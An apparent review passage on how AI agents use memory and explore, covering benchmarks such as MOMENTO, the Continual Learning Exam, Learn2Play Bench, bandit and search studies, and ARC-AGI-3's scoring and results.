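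Another experiment grouped the travel constraints by how many earlier decisions each one depended on. With the full history in its context window, the model met 48% of the constraints that depended on no earlier decisions and 15% of those at the end of a chain of four. The model had trouble working out what followed from that history, which is a problem of reasoning as much as memory.

An agent can also rely on its memory too much. *MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 161 service tasks, such as reservations and orders, in which a simulated customer returns after earlier sessions. The agent can search those sessions and use tools to look up the customer's current details. To pass, it must leave the database in the right state, give the customer what they asked for, and make the right tool calls in the right order.

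The best of five models, Gemma 4 31B, passed 78% of the tasks at least once in three attempts but only 48% on all three. Most failures were missing tool calls, and the missing calls were mostly checks, such as looking up a customer's membership status or benefits. Merin and colleagues conclude that the models treat old session history as current when they should check whether it still holds.

That reading is plausible, but there was no run without memory to compare with, and an assistant that is careless in general would skip checks in the same pattern. The scoring is also strict, since an assistant that skips a check fails even if it happens to be right. All five models were small or mid-sized, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

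### Learning from experience, and forgetting

Continual learning means getting better over a series of tasks while keeping what was useful from before. Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, write one step of it as:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for everything the harness keeps outside them, such as notes, saved procedures and past cases, e for the new experience, and U for the procedure that uses it to update θ or s. Suppose an agent's request to a calendar program fails because the program requires dates to start with the year. The agent can write that down for next time, which changes only s, or a developer can train the model on the corrected request, which changes θ. Most agents today learn only through s, because their weights are frozen during use.

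Changing a network's weights can cause catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of earlier abilities caused by later learning. A network stores many skills in the same weights, so adjusting them for a new task can make them worse for an old one. Researchers described the problem in 1989. Work from 2016 and 2017 reduced it by mixing old examples into the new training, limiting changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks, or adding new parts to the network.

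This kind of loss can't happen when the weights are frozen, but a similar one can happen in an external store. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls it functional forgetting. The record is still in the store, but as the store fills up, newer entries push the record so far down the search results that the model never sees it.

### The Continual Learning Exam

The exam itself, from October 2026, has 120 tasks written by more than 50 professionals. Each task is a ladder of five assignments in the same job. In one of them, the agent works for a team whose chip uses an old version of a processor design:

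1. List what has changed in the latest version and which bug fixes affect the team's chip.
2. Use that list to find out why a counter on the chip gives wrong readings.
3. Adapt the fixes to the old design and rerun every test from level 2.
4. Decide which security fixes matter, while keeping the earlier patches working.
5. Write a notice for customers about two chips already sold, after rerunning tests from levels 2 and 4 on an even older design.

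A grading agent checks each submission against about 27 requirements on average, and the submission passes only if it meets all of them. Failing a level ends the task, and the remaining levels count as failures. The exam runs its tasks in a series, so an agent can carry notes from one task to the next. In a second version of the exam, an agent that fails a level learns which category of requirement it missed and may resubmit once.

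Of the 17 combinations of model and harness tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best. It passed 42.2% of the 600 levels with one attempt per level. With feedback and a second attempt, it passed 47.7% and finished 28 tasks (23.3%). For the median combination, feedback and the second attempt added 5.3 percentage points to the share of levels passed. The median share of tasks not yet failed fell from 62.5% after level 1 to 8.3% after level 5.

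These figures alone don't measure learning, because the exam has no run in which the agent's retained experience is wiped. The 5.3 points don't measure it either, since they combine the effect of feedback with the effect of having another try. *Continual Learning Exam* describes an experiment that resets the harness before each task and keeps everything else the same, which would show the value of what an agent carries from one task to the next. To measure learning within a task, a researcher could start an agent at level 3 with the necessary files and compare it with one that had worked through levels 1 and 2. The exam's software allows such a start, but the published results don't include the comparison.

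Without these controls, a score measures ordinary skill at the job as well as memory. The first level of a task requires nothing from the levels above it, yet 14% of Claude Opus 5's tasks ended there even with a second attempt. Later levels are also harder in themselves because they have more requirements, an average of 37 at level 5 compared with 19 at level 1. An agent that forgot nothing and had an independent 98% chance of meeting each requirement would pass 68% of first levels and 48% of fifth levels.

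Scores can also rise from level to level without agents improving with experience. The median combination passed level 2 on 55% of the tasks where it had passed level 1, and level 5 on 80% of the tasks where it had passed level 4. The tasks on which an agent passes level 4 are the ones it was good at to begin with, and many combinations had only a handful of them.

Grading adds some noise. The grading agent agreed with people on 96.9% of individual requirements, which leaves nearly one disagreement per level on average, and one is enough to turn a pass into a failure. The comparison of harnesses is more reliable. Six models ran in both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, and all six did better in Hermes-Agent. With a second attempt, they passed an average of 28% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 17% in OpenClaw. The software around the model clearly matters, but this doesn't show whether the difference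 comes from how it handles memory.

### The same agent with and without its past

Two other benchmarks from 2026 do include the missing control. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start every time. They define the normalized gain as:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (highest possible score − score without)

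If a system scores 0.40 from a fresh start and 0.55 with experience, and the maximum score is 1, its gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25% of the possible improvement.

One of the six kinds of work is answering 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The database has cryptic column names, and it stores prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. An agent that remembers the quirks should need fewer queries on later questions. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, so part of what the agent learned becomes wrong.

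The highest gain was 25.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window. The same model gained 23.9% in Claude Code and 18.2% when it had to keep its own notepad. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history, 20.2% with Mem0, 8.6% with a system called ACE that maintains a playbook of lessons, and 7.8% with the notepad. ACE cost more than three times as much to run as the full history. The notepad and ACE results support Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that plain history beats dedicated memory systems, but Mem0 had about the same gain as full history, and the margins of error are wide.

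Agents held on to early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. GPT-5.4 with its full history learned while conditions stayed the same, but carried over almost nothing useful when they changed. In a task about disease studies, no system learned much, although experts had confirmed that there was a pattern to find.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has agents play newly invented text games several times each. The hidden rules often go against common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. A model can't know such rules from its training, so any improvement has to come from playing. The table shows the average score over all rounds, on a scale of roughly 0 to 100, and how much the score rose from the first rounds to the last.

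| What the agent carries to the next round | Kimi K3: average | Kimi K3: rise | Claude Opus 5: average | Claude Opus 5: rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 | +0.3 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Full history | 48.0 | +16.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Short lessons (Reflexion) | 40.4 | +14.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |
| Reasoning lessons (ReasoningBank) | 40.1 | +8.3 | 45.3 | +12.3 |
| Procedures from successful rounds (AWM) | 37.0 | +4.8 | 37.8 | +0.7 |
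| A prompt rewritten after each round (EvoTest) | 48.0 | +1.8 | 51.3 | +9.4 |
| Files and tools (OpenCode) | 50.2 | +17.1 | 53.8 | +21.3 |

This is good evidence that an agent with frozen weights can learn something new and use it. Both models improved when they had the full history, but not when they had no memory. Condensing the history into lessons did not reliably work better than keeping all of it. One likely reason is that a summary can turn a guess into a rule. In a game about forging gems, EvoTest tried one combination that failed and then told the agent to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. With the full history, the agent could have seen that this advice was based on a single failure.

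OpenCode, a harness for coding agents, did best with both models. It lets the model decide when to look back at earlier results, but it also lets the model run calculations and check a plan before acting, so memory alone doesn't explain its lead. Newer models did better in the same harness. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 61.0, with a rise of 23.0, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 56.1, with a rise of 23.8.

Even a correct memory didn't always lead to a good decision. In a game about a haunted inn, Claude Opus 5 could state the rules for which guests were safe in which rooms, but it gave each guest the first safe room until a later guest had no safe room left. In the next round, it saved rooms for the guests with the fewest options.

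Li and colleagues also changed the characters or layout between rounds while keeping the rules the same. As in the parking space example, the agent then has to recognize how an old experience applies to a new situation. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per round when nothing changed and by 2.2 points when these details changed. Claude Opus 5 improved by 4.1 and 3.5 points, respectively. In a game about pleasing a boss, Opus 5 applied a rule from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch. Weaker agents sometimes remembered that the third item on the menu had worked and chose the third item again after the menu had changed.

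Memory can make an agent perform worse than having none. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which a model repeatedly rewrote and condensed its own notes. The notes helped at first, but they helped less as the rewriting continued, and eventually the agent did worse than with no memory. The survey attributes the harm to the amount of rewriting, since no single bad entry could account for it.

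### Does memory have to be inside the model?

When GPT-4 was a leading model, Newman argued that long-term memory would have to become part of the network's architecture and training. He thought this would take a breakthrough comparable to attention, which he saw as the model's short-term memory. Newman, who said he had no practical experience with vector databases, considered them inadequate because they store entries separately, with no links between them, and the model can't edit them. He also doubted that a search for similar meaning would pick out the fact that the last technician had trouble parking over the fact that his name was Chip. He thought tools for reading and writing an ordinary database might work in principle, but only if someone found a way to train models to use them well in every situation.

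Some of this no longer holds. The complaint about editing is out of date because agents now write, correct and delete their own files. The two benchmarks with a control show that agents with frozen weights can improve a good deal over a series of tasks using only outside memory or a long context window. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues, contrary to Newman, that continual learning doesn't strictly require changing the weights. It offers this as a framework, and its curves of how memory improves with size are illustrations not based on measurements.

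Newman's doubts about search have held up better. The keyword search that missed the soundbar closely resembles his example of the parking space. Adding a separate memory system to a model often gave no benefit over plain history. The model also did worse with its own notepad than with an untouched record in Continual Learning Bench, so a model that can edit its memory doesn't necessarily edit it well.

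His point about training has some support too. Two models scored higher on the invented games in their own developers' harnesses than in OpenCode. Claude Opus 5 averaged 53.8 in OpenCode and 62.3 in Claude Code, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from 41.1 in OpenCode to 54.8 in Codex. Li and colleagues put this down partly to the models having been trained in those harnesses. If that is right, models do need training in how to use a memory, but the memory itself can stay in ordinary files. The experiment can't settle this, because the harnesses differ in many other ways, and even small differences can matter a lot. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a test built on games without instructions, also depend on whether the harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning.

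Nobody has yet directly compared memory stored in files with memory stored in a model's weights. *Continual Learning Exam* and Li and colleagues tested only frozen models, and Asawa and colleagues left out methods that update the weights, though they hope others will add them. A fair test would give the same model the same series of tasks, once with files and once with weights that change as it works, and then check what it had forgotten. The evidence so far shows that agents can learn from experience without built-in memory. It isn't yet known whether built-in memory would work better, or whether agents will need it for jobs that last months. Continual Learning Bench, for comparison, uses series of a few dozen problems.

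## Exploration when the best strategy is known

Memory only helps with things an agent has already come across. To find out anything else, the agent has to explore, even when exploiting what it already knows would bring more reward right now. The balance between exploring and exploiting is easiest to measure in problems so simple that mathematicians have worked out a good strategy for them. A researcher can then calculate how much an agent loses by using a different one.

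### Ten rounds with two slot machines

The standard problem is the multi-armed bandit, in which a player faces several slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Each round she plays one machine and sees only what that machine pays. Suppose there are two machines. Machine A pays $1 on 40% of plays, and machine B pays $1 on 70%.

A player who tries each machine once and then always plays the one with the higher average so far can get stuck on the worse machine. If A pays on its first try and B doesn't, the averages are 1 and 0. A's average will drift down towards 0.4 but can never reach 0, so the player never goes back to B. The chance of this start is 12% (0.4 × 0.3).

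Regret is the reward a player gives up by not choosing the best machine every time:

regret = (μ* − μ₁) + (μ* − μ₂) + … + (μ* − μ_T)

Here μ* is the average payout of the best machine, μ₁ is the average payout of the machine chosen in round 1, and so on up to the last round, T. The formula uses average payouts, not actual winnings, so a lucky streak on a worse machine doesn't lower the regret. Each play of A adds 30 cents of regret. The player who settles on A plays it nine times in ten rounds, for a regret of $2.70. Over a thousand rounds, her regret would be about $300.

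The upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB) avoids this trap by giving little-tried machines the benefit of the doubt:

1. Play each machine once.
2. Before every later round, give each machine a score, which is its average payout so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. A common bonus is c × √(ln t / n), where t is the number of the round, n is how often the player has tried that machine, and c is a constant that sets how much to explore.
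3. Play the machine with the highest score, update its average, and return to step 2.

The table shows both strategies after the same unlucky start, with c = 1. Each cell gives the machine and its payout in dollars.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | A 1 | B 0 | A 0 | A 0 | A 1 | A 0 | A 0 | A 1 | A 0 | A 1 | 4 |
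| UCB | A 1 | B 0 | A 0 | A 0 | B 1 | B 1 | B 1 | B 0 | B 1 | B 1 | 6 |

By round 5, A has paid once in three tries, so its UCB score is about 1.1 (0.33 plus a bonus of 0.73). B has paid nothing in its single try, but its bonus alone is 1.27, so UCB plays B next. UCB plays A three times in all, for a regret of 90 cents. A machine's bonus grows slowly while it isn't being played, so UCB never stops playing it for good. If the payout rates stay fixed, UCB's regret over a long run is close to the lowest that any strategy can achieve.

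### Where the missing reward went

A regret figure doesn't show whether an agent failed to find the good options or found them and didn't use them. Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, separate the two by calculating the best return available from what the agent has discovered so far. Suppose 10 points were possible, 7 were reachable from what the agent had found, and it earned 5:

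missing reward = (10 − 7) + (7 − 5) = 3 + 2

The agent lost 3 points to exploration and 2 to exploitation.

Grams and colleagues applied this to text-based mazes and grids of rooms, which contained balls worth 1 to 10 points. The agent was told to gather information about the balls. It could collect up to three balls per episode within a limited number of moves, and it kept a record of earlier episodes. After each episode, a program worked out the best route through the balls the agent knew about.

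In the last episode on the grids, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 38% of the possible reward, with 29 points of that loss due to poor exploration. OpenAI's o1-mini missed 43%, but only 6 points were due to poor exploration. It had found nearly everything worth finding, but spent its moves looking around instead of collecting. An agent that moved at random lost 32 points to poor exploration. Of the eleven models tested, most of them from 2024, only o1-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large explored clearly better than the random agent.

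Regret can rise even while an agent makes progress. In a small example from Grams and colleagues, an agent takes a low-reward detour and its regret goes from 6 to 12. The detour reveals a better route, so the part of the regret due to exploration falls from 6 to 3, and the other 9 points are reward the agent gave up to explore. The method requires calculating the best possible return, which is feasible in a small invented environment but rarely in a real task. When Grams and colleagues had a language model estimate it instead, the results were unreliable.

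### Settling too early

Language models can behave much like the strategy that got stuck on machine A. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gave models three search tasks that contain tempting but mediocre answers. Each query reveals one score, and a model's result is the best score it finds before its queries run out.

- **HillSearch:** The model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve with one tall, narrow peak and seven low hills.
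- **TreeSearch:** The model explores a branching tree. Some branches start well and then stop improving, while others start low and climb steadily.
- **MaxSatSearch:** The model sets 15 on/off switches to satisfy as many of 120 hidden conditions as it can. Eighty of these are copies of one condition on four switches, and the score gives no hint about those switches until all four are right.

For comparison, the researchers wrote a program of a few lines for each task. The HillSearch program spreads 80% of its queries across the whole range and uses the rest near the best point found. The table gives average scores with 48 queries. The best possible score is 1.

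| | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, more reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and higher-reasoning versions of two small models also failed to beat the simple programs. In the failed runs the researchers examined, Qwen2.5-7B kept querying around a low hill, followed a poor branch to its end, or changed only a few switches at a time. The two models tested with larger budgets gained less from them than the programs did.

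The same people designed the tasks to penalise early commitment and wrote the programs that the models were compared with. The full GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its scores may understate what it could do. Even so, the models were given the structure of each task and told to maximise the score, and programs a few lines long made better use of the same queries.

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li et al. (2026) found similar behaviour when an agent had to choose between colleagues. The agent passed 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to colleague A or colleague B. A was right 60% of the time and B 50%. Before each choice, the agent saw both track records and a reminder that a colleague with few attempts might deserve more. In 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to give nearly all the questions to one colleague, and in many runs that was B. UCB mostly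 favoured A but kept trying B.

Fifty questions are too few to tell 60% from 50% reliably, so some wrong choices were unavoidable. The stronger evidence that the agents explored too little is that they committed to one option within the first few rounds, and that Qwen2.5-7B often stayed with A even when A was right only 10% of the time. GPT-5 explored more than the other two but still often settled too soon. In a larger experiment with hard science questions, where GPT-5 could consult several other models, it chose the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B 294 times out of 297.

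### Do people explore better?

*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on two bandit problems that psychologists had already given to people. The models were GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

The first problem had two machines with fixed average payouts and lasted ten rounds. The 45 people, the models and the standard algorithms all did well, and their regret differed by about one bad choice. Ten rounds may be too few to separate them.

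The second problem had four machines and lasted 300 rounds. The average payouts drifted, so a machine that paid badly at the start could later become the best. The 31 people had lower regret than both the models and UCB. UCB's higher regret isn't surprising, because the rule treats a try from 200 rounds ago as if it were still good evidence. The best strategy is therefore known only for a particular kind of problem.

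The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each player's choices to separate two kinds of exploration. Random exploration is unpredictable switching, while directed exploration means choosing an option because little is known about it. People used both kinds. On the drifting machines, AI models without step-by-step reasoning switched more randomly than people did and tended to avoid the options they had the least information about.

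Reasoning before each choice greatly reduced the models' regret. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 did better than the standard algorithms and almost as well as the people, although reasoning models still did almost no directed exploration on this problem. When Zhang and colleagues extended the game with two fixed machines to 300 rounds, the models that reasoned the most roughly matched UCB.

### Reading the results and proposing options

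A model can also do badly on a bandit because it misreads its own results. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) tested exploitation alone by showing models a complete record of payouts and asking for the best option. With five options, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often failed to pick the one with the highest average payout, while GPT-5 mini always did.

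In harder versions, the best choice depended on the situation, such as which objects were in a room. A linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to the record, chose correctly about 70% of the time in these versions, even though the true relationship wasn't a straight line. Every model tested, including GPT-5.2, did worse than the regression.

The models did much better at proposing what to try. Harris and Slivkins asked a model to pick a short list from a very large set of options, then ran UCB on that list for 1,000 rounds. In a test with 1,682 films as the options and real users' ratings as the payouts, UCB averaged 735 points with lists of ten from the small model Mistral-7B, 672 with lists from Qwen-2.5, and 570 with random lists.

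In another task, GPT-4o suggested titles for a research paper after reading its abstract, and the reward was the similarity to the real title. In the six fields shown, its lists of five titles scored between 0.68 and 0.83, compared with 0.39 to 0.52 for a search through other papers' titles. That comparison favours the model somewhat, because the search couldn't write a new title. GPT-4o, Qwen-2.5, Mistral-7B and Gemma-3 also proposed useful answers to open-ended questions. In such tasks the options have meaningful names, so a model can draw on what it learned in training.

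The same knowledge can mislead. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave models three options that paid 75, 50 and 25 points. In the version with fixed payouts, trying each option once was enough to find the best. The paper scored regret from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

| Names of the options | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
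|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters and digits | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| "Highest" on the best option, "Lowest" on the worst | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| The same names swapped | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.27 |

UCB, which doesn't use the options' names, scored 0.15. Starting with the option called "Highest" is reasonable, but Qwen3 and OLMo mostly stayed with it and missed an option that paid three times as much. Gemini was much less affected here, though its regret rose to 0.56 in a clothing task with misleading descriptions. Models also explored more when the payouts were −25, −50 and −75, even though the gaps between them were the same as for the positive payouts. A plausible reason is that models treat a positive payout as a success before they have seen the other payouts.

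### Newer models in a simulated laboratory

*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, October 2026), a study from the company Xstendyl, tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol. The agent searches 160,000 possible protein variants for a good one and can make 60 measurements, in 15 rounds of four. Each reading is typically off by about 7%, so a high one may be luck. The agent can use each measurement to test a new variant or recheck an old one. At the end it names one variant and is scored only on that variant's true value.

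The study used one computer-generated set of values and two sets from real proteins, GB1 and PhoQ, with the names scrambled so that models couldn't answer from memory. In all three, the best variant is worth 8.76. The table compares the models with a simple strategy of mostly trying small changes to the best variant found so far.

| | Repeat measurements, generated set | Final pick, generated set | Final pick, GB1 | Final pick, PhoQ |
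|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 4.78 | 1.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 1.12 | 2.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 6.36 | 2.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 4.90 | 1.72 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 | 6.09 | 2.05 |

On the generated set, every model did worse than the simple rule, but for different reasons. Karim and Keon divide the shortfall much as Grams and colleagues do, into the loss from never measuring a better variant and the loss from picking the wrong one among those measured. Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 lost about 1 point by never measuring a better variant, compared with 0.67 for the rule, because they kept measuring the same few variants. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the rule but lost 0.38 points by picking the wrong variant, compared with 0.23 for the rule. In 78% of its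 runs, it had measured its final choice only once.

GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest model in any of these studies, scored lower than the simple rule on the generated set and higher on both proteins, though its lead was uncertain on GB1 and very small on PhoQ. The rule also had an advantage, because Karim and Keon chose its number of repeat measurements after seeing which setting worked best on each set. Some leading models of 2026 therefore still had this failure, but it was no longer universal, and the results are only weak evidence about still stronger models. All five models also worked without tools, whereas an agent in practical use could write and run its own search program.

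### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to restart the search. JafariRaviz and colleagues split a budget of 48 queries into four separate runs of 12 and kept the best answer. GPT-5's score on TreeSearch rose from 0.63 to 0.94, and GPT-5 nano with more reasoning rose from 0.48 to 0.96 on HillSearch. But GPT-5's score on MaxSatSearch fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.76.

Splitting the budget into four short runs helps when a model makes poor use of extra queries, although in principle it shouldn't, because one long run could include all the same queries. If a run of 12 queries succeeds 20% of the time and a run of 48 only 30%, the chance that at least one of four short runs succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%.

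Replacing the full record with a summary every few rounds also helped Qwen2.5-7B, the one model tested this way. With six summaries, its HillSearch score rose from 0.33 to 0.62. The harness's summaries listed the points in order and identified the gaps between them, which left the model less to work out when choosing where to look.

Another remedy is to calculate the exploration bonus outside the model. Choi et al. tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, which chose between two colleagues who were right 60% and 40% of the time. In 50% of runs with only the track records, the model was mostly using the worse colleague by the last ten rounds. Adding the UCB formula to the prompt reduced this to 23%. The model could follow the rule but couldn't reliably do the arithmetic, so the figure fell to zero when a calculator supplied the finished scores.

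The researchers then built a fuller version, MACE, which chooses the colleague for the agent and also considers how much the colleagues' answers differ. On the science questions, a mixed group of four models ended with an average accuracy of 58% using MACE, 46% when the models chose for themselves, and 44% with random choices. In a group of stronger models, MACE still led 77% to 72%, but regret was about the same, since it matters less whom an agent asks when all its colleagues are good.

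A list of new variants to try was the most effective help for agents that kept checking the same few. On GB1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 had spread their 60 measurements over an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different variants, respectively. When Karim and Keon gave them ten untried variants each round, ranked by a simple formula fitted to the agents' own measurements, their final picks improved by more than three points. A tidier summary of past measurements barely changed how often they repeated one. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem of rechecking too little, but using its last round to recheck its top candidates recovered only about a quarter of what it had lost by picking badly.

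More reasoning helps less reliably. It helped in the games with human players, but it made GPT-5 mini worse on two of the three search tasks. With reasoning switched on, Opus 4.7 still used most of its measurements on repeats.

Training can help or hurt. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), training Qwen3-4B to complete tasks reduced the share of an unfamiliar environment it discovered from 28.5% to 18.8%. Karim and Keon trained a small network from scratch on generated sets of values. It made better final picks than all five language models on the set used to test them, but it almost never repeated a measurement, so it hadn't learned when checking is worthwhile.

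## Exploration in unfamiliar environments without instructions

Unlike a player facing slot machines, an agent opening unfamiliar software may not know what its options are or what counts as winning. It has to find out what its actions do before it can choose well among them. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with a set of games that have no stated rules or goal. Leading models scored 0.5% or less on it in March 2026, and one scored 100% in November. It is hard to tell how much of that rise comes from better exploration, because the scores also depend on how much the harness lets a model remember.

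### Games with no rules

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the test, describes 135 games. The foundation runs a series of tests that the researcher François Chollet began in 2019. The first two versions used static puzzles, in which the test-taker works out a rule from a few examples, while the third requires the test-taker to act.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. The grid changes only after an action, so thinking for longer has no penalty.

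In the game tu93, for example, the player has to get through something like a maze with guards and moving patrols, but no text explains this. A newcomer has to find out which shape the keys control, which cells block it, what the guards do, and what ends the level. AI models receive a short prompt that says they are playing a game and should win, but doesn't describe what winning looks like.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player learned earlier. The designers could rely only on very basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. They couldn't use letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed, treating two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate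 programs combined.

Automated players tried up to a million random moves per game to make sure nobody could pass the later levels by luck. The foundation published 25 of the games. It uses 55 others to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for a competition. The public games are easier and lack many of the mechanics in the private ones.

The paper lists four components of what it calls agentic intelligence:

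- **Exploration:** acting to get information that the environment doesn't volunteer.
- **Modelling:** turning observations into a model that predicts what will happen next.
- **Goal-setting:** working out what to aim for.
- **Planning and execution:** finding a route to the goal and correcting it along the way.

The test doesn't score these separately, so a player who fails a level because they never work out the goal gets the same score as one who knows the goal but can't plan a route.

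### How people did

The foundation tested more than 450 members of the public in San Francisco. They earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Each person had one attempt at each game they tried, with a prompt to stop after 20 minutes and a cutoff at 30. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept the game only if at least two of them finished every level.

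The foundation describes the result as humans scoring 100%. This means that at least some of the people who tried each game solved it, not that a typical person would solve every game. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, all 10 players finished the game r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Across the 25 public games, people finished every level in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

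The 100% score for people is easy to misread. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from the public game logs that the average tester would score 48%. A forum user, momom2, called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had chosen its measure to get a striking result. That seems too harsh, since the paper states the selection rule openly and people did far better than the models of March 2026.

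### Scoring a game

The score depends on how few actions the agent needs. For each level, the foundation takes the people who completed it and finds the median number of actions they used. If the number of people is even, it uses the slower of the middle two. This median is the human baseline, and the level score is:

level score = (baseline actions / agent's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 10 earns 100%, one that takes 20 earns 25%, and one that takes 100 earns 1%. If the ratio weren't squared, an agent that needed twice as many actions as a person would get 50%, which the foundation considered too generous. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score.

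Later levels count for more, because the early ones are easy. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. In a game with five levels the weights add up to 15. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the fourth, and never finishes the fifth:

game score = (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 7/15, or 47%

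The game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 10/15, or 67%. The total score is the average over all games. The paper uses five levels in its examples, but the public games have six to ten, so the last level is worth from 29% of the game score in a six-level game down to 18% in a ten-level game.

The paper is inconsistent about how large a bonus an agent can earn for beating the baseline. Its text limits the score for a level to 115%, but its formula limits the ratio of baseline actions to the agent's actions to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows 132%. ARC Prize's documentation currently sets the maximum at 115% per level, as the paper's text does.

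The difference can matter when an agent is fast on some levels and slow on others. Suppose a five-level game has a baseline of 10 actions per level, and an agent takes 8 actions on each of the first four levels and 20 on the last. The agent would score 85% under the documented rule and 96.5% under the paper's formula.

ARC Prize added the bonus on 14 April 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*. Before then, the baseline was the second-best player and a level could earn no more than 100%. ARC Prize had found that one unlucky early choice could ruin a good player's score. The changes raised scores by only about half a point.

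### From 0.5% to 100%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. Much simpler programs had already made some progress. In a preview contest in the summer of 2025, the best entry scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It used a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture, and it tried as many of those actions as it could. This crude form of exploration sometimes led to a win by chance.

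In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the ARC Prize team attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, which let it explore and plan with less help.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its results on the 55 semi-private games in two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The "provider adapter" uses OpenAI's system for managing the context window, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

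| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (own notes) | Provider adapter (reasoning preserved) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra, run with the provider adapter at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised the organisers, who had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even after learning to solve the games. They now describe a more all-or-nothing pattern, in which a model that has understood a game plays it about as efficiently as a person, or more so.

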